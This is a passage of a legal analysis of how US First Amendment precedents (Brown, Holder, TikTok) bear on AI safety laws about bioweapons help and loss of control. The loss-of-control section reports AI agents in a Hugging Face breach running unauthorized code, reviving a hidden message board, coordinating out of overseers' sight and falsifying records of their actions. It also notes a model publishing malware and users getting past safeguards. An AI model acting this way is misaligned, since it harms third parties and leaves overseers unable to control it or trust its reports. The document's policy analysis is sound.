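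Computer-based tests have produced much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert results. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

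The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Similar models made novices four times as accurate on written problems but produced no clear gain in the laboratory. The studies had different participants and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives a court good reason to distrust written tests as a measure of physical danger. A state relying on Zhang's result would have proved that models give people better answers, but would still need to prove that those answers lead to a working weapon.

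Possible explanations for the gap include tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly, and bad advice from the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the laboratory trial for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND. They found many errors in one task's planning stage, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original count suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent. The rate would have been 21 percent if the original count had been correct.

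The researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current models, but the improvement doesn't prove that they are dangerous, because novices with better plans might still get stuck at a later step. No published laboratory trial has yet tested whether novices do better with 2026 models.

Evidence from any trial of this kind will go out of date, as the record did in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and by the end of 2026 developers had replaced the models it tested several times. GovAI, an AI governance institute, warns in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and recommends new trials every six months. It adds that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. If courts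 accept only laboratory proof about the model on sale, states will never be able to provide it, because their trials will always have tested an older model.

Uncertainty that would defeat a ban on certain answers can still justify a duty to test. A state could show a judge the two conflicting studies and argue that developers should test each new model because no one can otherwise say how dangerous it is. That argument does not depend on what the tests find. Uncertainty cannot justify a duty to adopt safeguards in the same way, and the evidence for that duty is weaker than the evidence on cyberattacks.

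The trial may also have studied the wrong people. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. That is plausible, since experts can recognize bad advice and already have the practical skill. But they also need a model's help less, so the state would have to measure the benefit separately for experts. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), by contrast, argues that inexperience is a weak barrier, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If that is right, the difference between the trial's two groups matters less than the fact that a few people in each group completed the core tasks.

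Automation could eventually remove the need for some of that skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. He also notes that people built, stocked and repaired the laboratory, that it worked only with DNA and RNA, and that its creators did not show that novices could use it for dangerous work. A court could accept this as evidence of a trend, but it proves little about present danger.

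Even a model that gave excellent advice would supply only part of what an attacker needs. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" because the attacker still has to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. She adds that researchers find it very hard to test the whole path from question to attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold increase in novices' success with AI in a future trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The 2025 trial's estimates were below a fivefold effect even at the top of the interval.

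Guerra's team also found that open-weight models have biological capabilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards is cheap and easy. This makes it harder for a state to defend a law that requires safeguards only on the largest developers' systems, because an attacker could switch to a model without them. The finding better supports restricting the release of weights, but that would burden speech much more.

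Developers have started to measure how much risk one more model adds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, compares how much an early version of Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a virus. That is close to the comparison a court would want. But the trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

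### Developers' warnings about their own models

A state could also quote the developers. Anthropic's system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological danger, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

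These statements would be strong evidence in a lawsuit by the company that made them. American evidence rules let a state use a party's own statements against it, and a company would struggle to convince a judge that a danger is imaginary after telling the public that it is significant. The statements would be weaker evidence in a suit by a trade association or a rival. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate, since customers and investors can take a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. They benefit equally from finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, because that helps them sell it.

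Developers may also take precautions without having proof of a risk. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic added protections for both thresholds even though it judged that the model had crossed only one. In 2025 the company had applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 before determining that the model required them. A company may sensibly guard against a risk it cannot rule out, so a developer could explain its safeguards as caution and deny that they are an admission.

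A judge would have trouble checking the threshold findings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which covers the later Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depended mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts found that the model lacked good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Two careful teams could disagree about whether a model has these shortcomings, and under *Brown* their disagreement would count against the state.

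The strongest warning is also limited because it concerns Mythos 5 without safeguards, and the developer would point to its filters. The state's best answer is Zhang's finding that most novices got sensitive information despite safeguards, though that study tested models from 2025.

### Loss of control

Loss of control can mean anything from an agent that exceeds its permissions in a single test to a system that nobody can shut down. The public record from 2026 has many mild examples and no extreme ones.

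The Hugging Face breach is again the most detailed case. In early July, OpenAI's staff cleared the agents' first message board while repairing a server, but the leaders handling the repair did not know the board existed. By July 8, agents had made another. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code, then ran it when a different agent posted "GO". In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified the record of what they had done, though only on a small scale. Some agents refused to join the attack, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

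*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood researcher's summary of the joint investigation, reports that the agents were trying to pass a test and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did not always work well together, and some interfered with each other's work. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the runs and quarantined the main model's weights. By then, more than ten days had passed since the second message board appeared, and the agents had spent the last week of that time inside OpenAI's own systems.

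OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control is now possible. Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, and said it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the signs in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noticed them but concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The newest model stopped. Anthropic suggested that more advanced models may respond better, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. They are too few for a state to prove that the danger is growing or for a developer to prove that it is going away.

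The breaches also raise doubts about reassuring test results. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behavior in an automated assessment. The company later discovered that the model had published malware on the open internet, and said it had fallen short of ideal behavior in that episode. Opus 5's system card rates that model's alignment risk as "very low". A judge who gives less weight to alarming results because they come from simulations should treat reassuring simulations the same way.

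METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. These incidents give a law covering the whole industry a stronger basis than two companies' mistakes would. A duty to report and investigate incidents fits this evidence very well. The actual problem is that agents exceed their instructions and their developers sometimes fail to notice for weeks, and the transcripts show each step of the causal link.

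The claim that an AI system could escape control permanently and kill a large part of humanity has no comparable support, and a state would rely on expert opinion to defend it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell comparing the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A September poll by AP and the research group NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, which may explain why legislators act but does not prove a risk.

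Amodei's figure is a personal estimate about future systems, not an experimental result. It doesn't contradict his company's assessment that Opus 5 carries very low risk, because that assessment doesn't cover future systems, but a developer's lawyer would certainly present the two together. Barthold and others in the field think the fear is overblown, and a judge has no obvious way to decide who is right. The incidents of 2026 make a legislature's inference about future agents more reasonable than it was a year earlier, which would help a state that could rely on the cable television precedent. The fear of losing control is mostly about what agents do, so a well-drafted law against loss of control has a fair chance of being reviewed under intermediate scrutiny, the easier test that precedent applied.

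## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project: deference on national security

Much of the evidence on AI harms is uncertain, and under *Brown* the government loses when its evidence is uncertain. The federal government does have one strong precedent in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on peaceful speech in that case, although the government had offered no evidence that such speech had ever contributed to an attack. The majority deferred to Congress and the State Department because the law concerned foreign terrorism. A government defending an AI safety law would argue that engineered pandemics call for the same deference.

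### Peaceful training for terrorist groups

The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organization in Los Angeles, worked with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group fighting the Turkish government. It wanted to train PKK members to resolve disputes under international law, teach them to petition the United Nations, and campaign for the rights of Kurds in Turkey. Other plaintiffs planned similar help for the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka. All the plaintiffs said they supported only the groups' lawful activities.

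In 1996 Congress made it a crime to give "material support" to any foreign organization that the Secretary of State designates as terrorist, and in 1997 the Secretary designated both groups. Material support includes money, weapons, training, services, personnel, and expert advice or assistance. Congress defined training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and expert advice as advice that draws on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge. Prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew of the group's designation or its terrorism, but not that he intended any harm. The maximum sentence at the time was 15 years.

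The plaintiffs sued before anyone had prosecuted them. Over 12 years they mostly won in the lower courts, which found the terms that covered speech too vague. In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled for the government, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law plainly covered the planned training and that Congress could forbid it. He reasoned that outside help can free resources for violence, and that it lends a group legitimacy, which helps it recruit members and raise money. He added that the groups might misuse the training, by negotiating to buy time to recover or by using international legal bodies to disrupt their opponents.

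Roberts added that, under the dissent's reasoning, Congress could not have stopped Americans from training the Japanese government in peaceful dispute resolution during World War II. Rory Little (2010), in *U.S. Supreme Court Brief Prepared by Professor Rory Little*, suspects that Roberts included this to keep the vote of Justice John Paul Stevens, who had served in the Navy during that war. Roberts's comparison likens a terrorist group to an enemy state in wartime, and is much harder to apply to an American software company.

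### The evidence the Court accepted

The government relied mainly on two pieces of evidence. One was Congress's statement in the 1996 law that foreign terrorist organizations are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution to them facilitates that conduct. The other was an affidavit by Kenneth McKune, a State Department official, who said that any support would very likely contribute to the groups' violence, whatever the giver intended.

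Roberts gave two reasons for accepting so little evidence. These threats change and information about them is hard to get, so judges are poorly placed to second-guess officials. The law was also preventive, punishing aid that makes attacks more likely rather than the attacks themselves. He concluded that a government trying to prevent "imminent harms" in international affairs and national security does not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to its factual conclusions. Courts later relied on this reasoning to uphold the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

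A developer would stress the word "imminent". But, as Mark and Scher point out, the Court did not require the government to prove that either group was planning an imminent attack. The word therefore had little effect on the decision, and a federal lawyer could reasonably argue that a pathogen attack some years away also qualifies.

In *The First Amendment's Borders*, David Cole (2012) argues that even this evidence did not address the question. The congressional finding was about "contributions" and did not mention speech, and he says Congress had heard no evidence to support it. McKune's affidavit did not cover whether human rights training helps terrorists. Roberts also used several arguments the government had not made, including that a petition to the United Nations might bring the PKK money, although the UN's human rights bodies cannot award damages. Cole represented the plaintiffs,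 so he is not a neutral source, but readers can check these points against the record, and Justice Stephen Breyer made several of them in his dissent.

Robert Chesney's *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* gives a more favorable account. It correctly notes that the majority did not rely on deference alone, because it also concluded for itself that Congress was right. But the justices reached that conclusion by reasoning about what terrorist groups might do, without studies or testimony on the point. In *Brown*, California offered much better evidence, including randomized experiments on video games, and lost. The quality of the evidence therefore can't explain why the two cases came out differently.

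### Which level of scrutiny Roberts applied

The government argued that the law regulated conduct and needed to pass only the intermediate test from the draft card case, *United States v. O'Brien*. All nine justices rejected that argument. Roberts held that, as applied to these plaintiffs, the law depended on the content of their speech, because they could talk to the PKK about some things but not teach it a specific skill. He said that a "more demanding" standard applied but never used the words "strict scrutiny".

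Lawyers have since disagreed about the standard Roberts applied. Chesney reads the decision as applying strict scrutiny, and thinks this might prove the most important part of it because it could help future challengers. Cole agrees that strict scrutiny was the right test, since the precedents Roberts cited had applied it, but says Roberts used a "deferential" version that the Court had never applied to a content-based speech law. Under ordinary strict scrutiny, the government would have had to show that banning this particular training was necessary, which its lawyers had not argued. Cole thinks the justices should have sent the case back to a lower court for evidence, as they did in the first cable television case.

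In 2025, the Supreme Court partly settled which level of scrutiny *Holder* had applied, when the majority in the Texas case counted it as the Court's one example of a speech law passing strict scrutiny. The majority called it an unusual application because it had deferred to the government on national security. *Holder* therefore shows that a content-based safety law can survive strict scrutiny. But it helps a government defending an AI law less than it might seem to, because the Court has tied that result to national security.

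### The limits and the dissent

Roberts limited the decision by noting that other applications of the same law to speech might fail. The Court did not suggest that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government could show that the speech helped foreign terrorists. It also did not suggest that Congress could apply the same ban to support for domestic organizations.

Chesney found that the government had prosecuted many people for material support since 2001, but that few if any of those cases resembled the Humanitarian Law Project's plans. He also points to a little-used part of the law that lets the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General, approve training or advice that would otherwise be a crime. A law restricting AI help with weapons could include a similar exemption for vetted biologists.

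Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, and took the unusual step of reading his dissent aloud, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups*. He accepted that fighting terrorism is a compelling interest, but he wanted specific evidence that teaching human rights law helps terrorists and found none. He thought the argument that such teaching lends terrorist groups legitimacy had no natural stopping point, because independent praise for the PKK would also lend it legitimacy, yet the law allowed that. In the Cold War cases, the Court had protected people who joined the Communist Party to pursue only its lawful aims, even though their membership also lent the party respectability.

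Breyer would have saved the law by reading it to cover speech only when the speaker knows or intends that it will assist terrorism. Under a similar reading of an AI law, a company that sold a model to people it knew were planning an attack would be liable, while one that tried to refuse weapons requests would not. That would protect ordinary developers well, but it would not cover a careless company whose filters an anonymous user gets past, which is the case a safeguard duty is meant to prevent.

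### Why Holder and Brown came out differently

The Court decided *Brown* a year after *Holder*, and two justices, Antonin Scalia and Anthony Kennedy, were in the majority both times. Elena Kagan, who had argued *Holder* for the government as Solicitor General, joined the *Brown* majority against California. Breyer dissented in both cases, demanding hard evidence from Congress in *Holder* and deferring to California's legislature in *Brown*. His *Brown* dissent cited *Holder* as an example of deference under strict scrutiny, but Scalia's majority opinion did not discuss it, so judges have to work out for themselves what separates the two decisions.

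| | *Holder* (2010) | *Brown* (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicted the harm | Congress and the State Department | A state legislature |
| Foreign connection | Two foreign groups, one of them fighting a US ally | None |
| Kind of harm | Killings by groups that had already killed many people | Aggression in children |
| Kind of proof | A one-sentence finding and an affidavit | Disputed psychological studies |
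| Speech left open | Anything said independently of the groups | Games for adults, and for minors whose parents bought them |

The most important facts were probably that the federal government was defending the law and that the case involved foreign groups. Both relate to Roberts's stated reason for deferring, which was that officials know things about foreign threats that judges can't easily find out. A state legislature reading published studies of video games has no such advantage over a court.

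A foreign connection is not enough by itself to win deference, however. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that private groups had to declare their opposition to prostitution to get federal money for fighting AIDS abroad. *Speech Beyond Borders*, a law review article, contrasts that case with *Holder* to show how much weight judges give to the government's foreign policy concerns. Invoking national security is not enough either. The government did so in the Pentagon Papers case, without a statute behind it, and lost. In *Holder*, Congress had passed the law and the executive had applied it to named groups.

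The kind of harm also mattered, but this helps AI laws less than the size of a pandemic suggests. The PKK and the Tamil Tigers had a long record of attacks, some of which had harmed Americans, so the justices only had to predict whether training would help people who were already violent. Nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with a model's help, so a court would have to predict both whether someone would attempt one and what effect the model's help would have.

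The table leaves out a difference that may be just as important for AI. The Humanitarian Law Project knew which groups it wanted to teach, and the law applied only because they were designated terrorist organizations. A video game company sells to the public, and so does a company that runs a chatbot. The material-support law would already apply if a developer knowingly gave a designated group technical advice on weapons. Most proposed AI rules are much broader because they restrict what a model may tell anyone.

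### Weapons proliferation and loss of control

Mark and Scher think that *Holder* can support AI regulation. They focus on the argument that support is fungible, meaning that help with one thing frees resources for another. The training was not dangerous in itself, but it left the groups better able to pursue violent ends. They argue that an open model with dangerous capabilities would similarly remove some of the limits on what attackers can do. They also note that the Court did not require the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage of the Pentagon Papers test or rule out preventing speculative future harms as a compelling interest. They conclude that the spread of biological weapons would fit the precedent, while loss of control "may prove too abstract for certain courts".

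They are right about the contrast, but the better reason for it is whether there is a human enemy. A pathogen made with a model's help would be a weapon for a terrorist or a hostile state, and intelligence agencies are responsible for judging what such people want and can do. When a system acts against its developer's wishes, there may be no foreign adversary. The danger then comes from how the software behaves, which intelligence agencies understand no better than the engineers do.

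Fungibility is a weaker basis for the argument because almost any useful tool frees resources. A chatbot that does a terrorist group's accounts saves it time, but nobody would conclude that Congress can ban accounting answers for everyone. The case for a rule on weapons help is stronger without the fungibility argument, because step-by-step advice on making a pathogen contributes directly to the attack and is, in that respect, more dangerous than anything the Humanitarian Law Project proposed to teach.

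Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Loss of control is less abstract now that courts can read transcripts of agents exceeding their instructions, though a catastrophe resulting from such behavior is still a prediction.

### The case against deferring on domestic companies

Roberts's limit on domestic organizations is the most obvious obstacle, and one court has already enforced it. The Treasury Department had frozen the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity it suspected of supporting terrorism. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the government could not forbid another Oregon group to campaign with the charity. Cole explains that the judges accepted preventing terrorism as a compelling aim, but found that the government had not shown a ban on joint speech to be necessary once it had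 frozen the charity's money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California, which that court covers, so its ruling would bind the trial judges there.

Still, an American developer can't expect to avoid deference just because it is American. The Humanitarian Law Project was an American organization too, and it lost. In both cases the judges looked at who would receive the help. The developer would do better to argue that most of its users are in the United States and have no connection with any foreign enemy. That argument weakens for open-weight models, because a foreign group can download the weights as easily as an American student can.

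A further problem for the government is that Roberts specifically declined to approve restrictions on independent speech. A developer that publishes a model is not acting on a terrorist group's behalf, any more than a newspaper is when a terrorist reads it. Cole concludes that the decision does the least damage if courts apply it only to cases that share all three of its special features: the speaker coordinates with the recipient, the recipient is foreign, and the speech affects national security. A general rule on chatbot answers usually involves only the last of these.

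The reason for deferring is also weaker when the evidence is technical. Much of what is known about a model's dangers comes from its developer, independent evaluators and published trials. Courts can hear testimony about this evidence and allow cross-examination, as they do in patent and medical cases. Officials might still know more about some matters, such as a foreign group's attempts to obtain a pathogen or the results of tests that used classified weapons data. Courts could reasonably defer on those points without deferring on everything else the government says about AI.

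Deference could also be abused. If officials could get relaxed review just by calling a company's product a security threat, they could use that power against a company whose politics they disliked. This became a practical question in June 2026, when the federal government issued an export order restricting two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Calvert and Hayes, 2012) studied six free speech decisions of the Roberts Court and concluded that deference is a wildcard that justices can play under any level of scrutiny. It also quotes a 1978 decision in which the Court said that judges must make their own inquiry in free speech cases, whatever a legislature has found. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Court refused to treat national defense as a goal that justifies any law, and struck down a ban on Communist Party members working in defense plants.

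Supporters of an AI law can reply that judges who refuse all deference may block a rule whose best evidence is secret. But the government can show a judge classified evidence privately, so the judge can test the claim without exposing the source. Roberts himself wrote that national security concerns do not excuse judges from doing their own job.

### A federal rule on each danger

If Congress held hearings that included intelligence officials and then required developers to stop their models from giving practical help with biological weapons, a court would probably follow *Holder* in deciding whether the danger is real. The government could rely on what it knows about foreign groups' interest in pathogens. An inconclusive laboratory trial would no longer defeat the law, because the government would not bear the whole risk of uncertainty.

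The same court would probably look more closely at whether the rule fitted the danger, as the judges did in the Oregon case. A developer could point out that since 1999 federal law has punished anyone who teaches how to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending, or knowing that the recipient intends, to use it for a violent federal crime. The government would answer that a chatbot's developer rarely knows what a user intends, so that law leaves the problem unsolved. This seems a good answer for a rule limited to specific, practical steps with an exemption for vetted researchers, but it would not save a rule that blocked ordinary biology answers.

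An agency that imposed the same rule without a new statute would have a weaker claim to deference. It might have the executive's expertise, but in *Holder* the government could also rely on the judgment of Congress.

The government might not need *Holder* to defend a federal rule on loss of control. Rules on containing agents, monitoring them and reporting incidents govern mainly what systems do, so a judge would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and defer to Congress's reasonable predictions, as in the cable television case. If the rule restricted what a model may say, a court would be more likely to follow *Brown*. The government could prove that agents have escaped their limits, but would struggle to prove that restricting a model's words would prevent such escapes. It could attract more deference by tying the rule to foreign attacks, for example by requiring developers to protect weights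 from theft by hostile states, but that deference would cover the threat of theft and not the risk that a model will act on its own.

### The same rules passed by a state

A state would have much less claim to deference. The Constitution gives national defense and foreign relations to the federal government, and California has no embassies or foreign intelligence service. Winkler found that federal speech laws survived strict scrutiny almost three times as often as state ones, which fits this pattern, though most of the cases he counted had nothing to do with security.

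A state that sought deference by describing its AI law as a defense against foreign attackers could weaken its position, because it would invite the objection that the law interferes with federal foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court invalidated a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. Three years later the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose information about policies sold in Europe before 1945, because it conflicted with the president's diplomacy.

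A state could instead rely on its traditional responsibility for public health and crime. Judges sometimes defer to states on these subjects, but the pandemic cases show that this deference can end quickly. In May 2020, the Court refused to block California's limits on church attendance, and Roberts wrote that officials facing medical and scientific uncertainty need broad latitude. In November, with a new justice on the Court, a majority applied strict scrutiny to New York's limits on worship and blocked them over his dissent. Those cases concerned religious freedom, but they suggest that a state cannot count on deference even during a deadly pandemic.

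States have one encouraging precedent on proof, *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court upheld a Florida rule that stopped candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign donations. Roberts, writing in part for only four justices, applied strict scrutiny but accepted that public confidence in judges does not lend itself to documentary proof. Mark and Scher cite the case for the separate point that a law must be narrowly tailored but not "perfectly tailored". A state could use both points to defend a narrow rule on weapons help. But showing that a chatbot can help an amateur make a virus takes expert evidence, whereas most people can see for themselves why a judge should not ask lawyers for money.

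A court would therefore probably follow *Brown* in reviewing a state rule on AI help with biological weapons, and on the evidence published by late 2026 the state would probably lose. Its best chance would be to rely on federal expertise. If a federal agency had tested a model and published a finding that the model gave real help with weapons, the state could put that finding in the record. The judge could then weigh an expert body's evidence without having to defer to the state. A contrary federal finding, or a federal policy of leaving models unrestricted, would hurt the state's case just as much.

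A state rule on loss of control would be easier to defend because it would depend less on deference. If the rule dealt with agents' conduct, the state would need substantial evidence of a real problem. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three incidents provide that evidence for duties to contain agents and report what they do. The state would still have trouble if it claimed to be preventing human extinction, because no court has deferred to a state on that kind of prediction and *Holder* gives judges little reason to do so.

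## TikTok v. Garland: a security law upheld against a platform

In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose distribution in the United States. About 170 million Americans used TikTok to post and watch short videos. In *Holder*, the Court had deferred to the government about armed groups that had already killed many people, but here it did not require proof that China had ever used TikTok against Americans. The case is therefore the closest the Court has come to approving limits on a popular technology because of a predicted security harm, though the justices warned that their ruling was narrow.

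### Sell the app or lose the market

President Joe Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on April 24, 2024. The Act made it unlawful for other companies, such as app stores and hosting services, to distribute, update or host TikTok in the United States, but it did not directly forbid TikTok to do anything. The ban would begin 270 days later, on January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". This meant a sale that the President found would end Chinese control and leave no working relationship between the American business and ByteDance, including any cooperation on the algorithm that picks each user's videos or any agreement to share data.

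The Act named ByteDance and TikTok. It also let the President apply the same rule to other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea if they had more than a million monthly users. He first had to give public notice and explain the threat in a report to Congress.

The government gave two reasons for the law. China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans, for instance to blackmail officials or recruit spies. It could also secretly change which videos Americans saw.

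### The evidence

Officials had worried about TikTok since 2018. In August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American assets and separately banned certain dealings with the company, but two courts blocked the ban because it exceeded his emergency powers. TikTok then negotiated with the Biden administration for about two years. Its last offer, in August 2022, would have created a separate American subsidiary, limited the data that went to ByteDance, had the software company Oracle inspect its code, and let the government shut the platform down in some circumstances. Officials refused because some data would still have gone to China, ByteDance engineers would still have written the code, and the government did not think it could check whether the company kept its promises.

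TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the Act in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the judges accepted sworn statements from intelligence and FBI officials about what China wanted and could do. China had stolen personal files from the federal personnel agency, financial data on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting company and, almost certainly, health data on nearly 80 million more from an insurer. Chinese law required companies to hand over data on request. A Communist Party committee with at least 138 employees operated inside ByteDance, which had censored content outside China when Beijing demanded it.

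The government admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The judges said the government may rely on its informed judgment and need not wait for a risk to materialize.

Officials had thus proved a motive and a means, and they inferred the harm. A government defending an AI law could try the same approach, using intelligence on groups that want biological weapons to show motive and tests of a model to show means. But the inference about TikTok was much more direct. A state that had already stolen Americans' data by hacking would probably also ask for data it could legally demand, whereas someone who wants a pathogen and gets good advice from a chatbot still has to make it.

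*DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned against giving up free speech now to guard against a possible future harm. That objection would have had force under *Brown*, but the judges followed *Holder*.

### Secret evidence

Congress held classified briefings and hearings before it passed the Act. In court, the government filed parts of its brief and evidence under seal, so TikTok's lawyers could not read them. TikTok objected and asked the judges to appoint a special master, an outside official, to help the court sort out the evidence. The D.C. Circuit accepted the sealed filings but relied only on the public ones. The justices did the same, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased. He thought secret evidence raised obvious constitutional concerns, because a party normally gets a chance to rebut the evidence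 against it. He suggested that Congress or the committee that writes the federal court rules might find a fair way to handle such evidence.

Some of the best evidence about AI may also be secret. Neither decision forbids judges to use secret evidence, but the government did not win by relying on it in either case. Officials who expect a lawsuit should therefore declassify enough evidence for the public record alone to support the law.

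TikTok argued that Congress had to make findings explaining why it had acted, and the D.C. Circuit disagreed. But a House committee's report later mattered at the Supreme Court because it showed which of the two dangers had concerned Congress most.

### Two routes to the same result

| | D.C. Circuit, December 2024 | Supreme Court, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the First Amendment apply? | Yes | Assumed, not decided |
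| Test | Strict scrutiny, assumed | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Reason that justified the law | Data collection and covert manipulation, each enough alone | Data collection |
| Less restrictive alternatives | None would work almost as well | The law need not be the least restrictive |
| Result | Upheld, 3–0 | Upheld, 9–0 |

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for two of the three appeals judges, found the Act's text neutral because it concerned who controlled the app. The worry about manipulation was harder to classify because it referred to what Americans might see. He assumed that strict scrutiny applied and held that the Act satisfied it. He stressed that this conclusion depended on the facts, above all on years of work by Congress and two presidents.

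Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny. Congress had limited foreign control of radio since 1912, and he saw the TikTok law as part of that tradition. He also thought the concern that China could manipulate content on TikTok did not depend on any particular message, since China might even promote anti-Chinese videos if they gave it an excuse to do something it wanted to do.

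In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), an unsigned opinion issued a week after oral argument, the Supreme Court was unsure whether the Act regulated speech. TikTok could name no case in which the Court had treated a rule on corporate ownership as a direct regulation of expression. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied because an effective ban would plainly burden users. It then found the Act's text content-neutral, partly because TikTok could not escape the law by changing its videos, and found the aim of protecting data content-neutral too.

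TikTok argued that the worry about manipulation tainted the whole law. The justices didn't decide whether that worry was content-based, or which test applies when a law has both a neutral reason and a content-based one. They didn't need to, because they found that Congress would have passed the Act for data protection alone. By the same reasoning, an AI law aimed at both cyberattacks and weapons advice could still receive intermediate scrutiny if the legislative record showed that lawmakers would have passed the same rule for cyberattacks alone.

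TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to get it. In response, the Supreme Court deferred both to Congress's prediction, as in the cable television case, and to the government's national security judgment, as in *Holder*. A federal AI law that qualified for both kinds of deference would need much less proof than *Brown* requires.

Two justices wrote separately. Justice Sonia Sotomayor saw no need to assume that the First Amendment applied, because precedent left no doubt that it did. Gorsuch seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he found the interest in data compelling and the remedy suitable. He refused to endorse the concern about manipulation, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He distinguished speaking in concert with a foreign adversary from letting it spy on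 Americans.

A government defending an AI law under strict scrutiny will want to cite Ginsburg's opinion. Lyons (2024), in *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban*, called the Act one of the rare statutes to survive that test. But the justices affirmed on a different ground, so they neither approved nor rejected Ginsburg's reasoning. Five months later, the majority in the Texas case did not count the TikTok law alongside *Holder* as having survived strict scrutiny.

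### Alternatives and gaps

TikTok's users suggested several less restrictive alternatives to a forced sale. The D.C. Circuit answered that disclosure cannot remedy manipulation that nobody can detect, and that a ban on collecting location and contact data would leave other data exposed. It also said that barring the app from government employees' personal phones would not protect their relatives or teenagers who might later work for the government.

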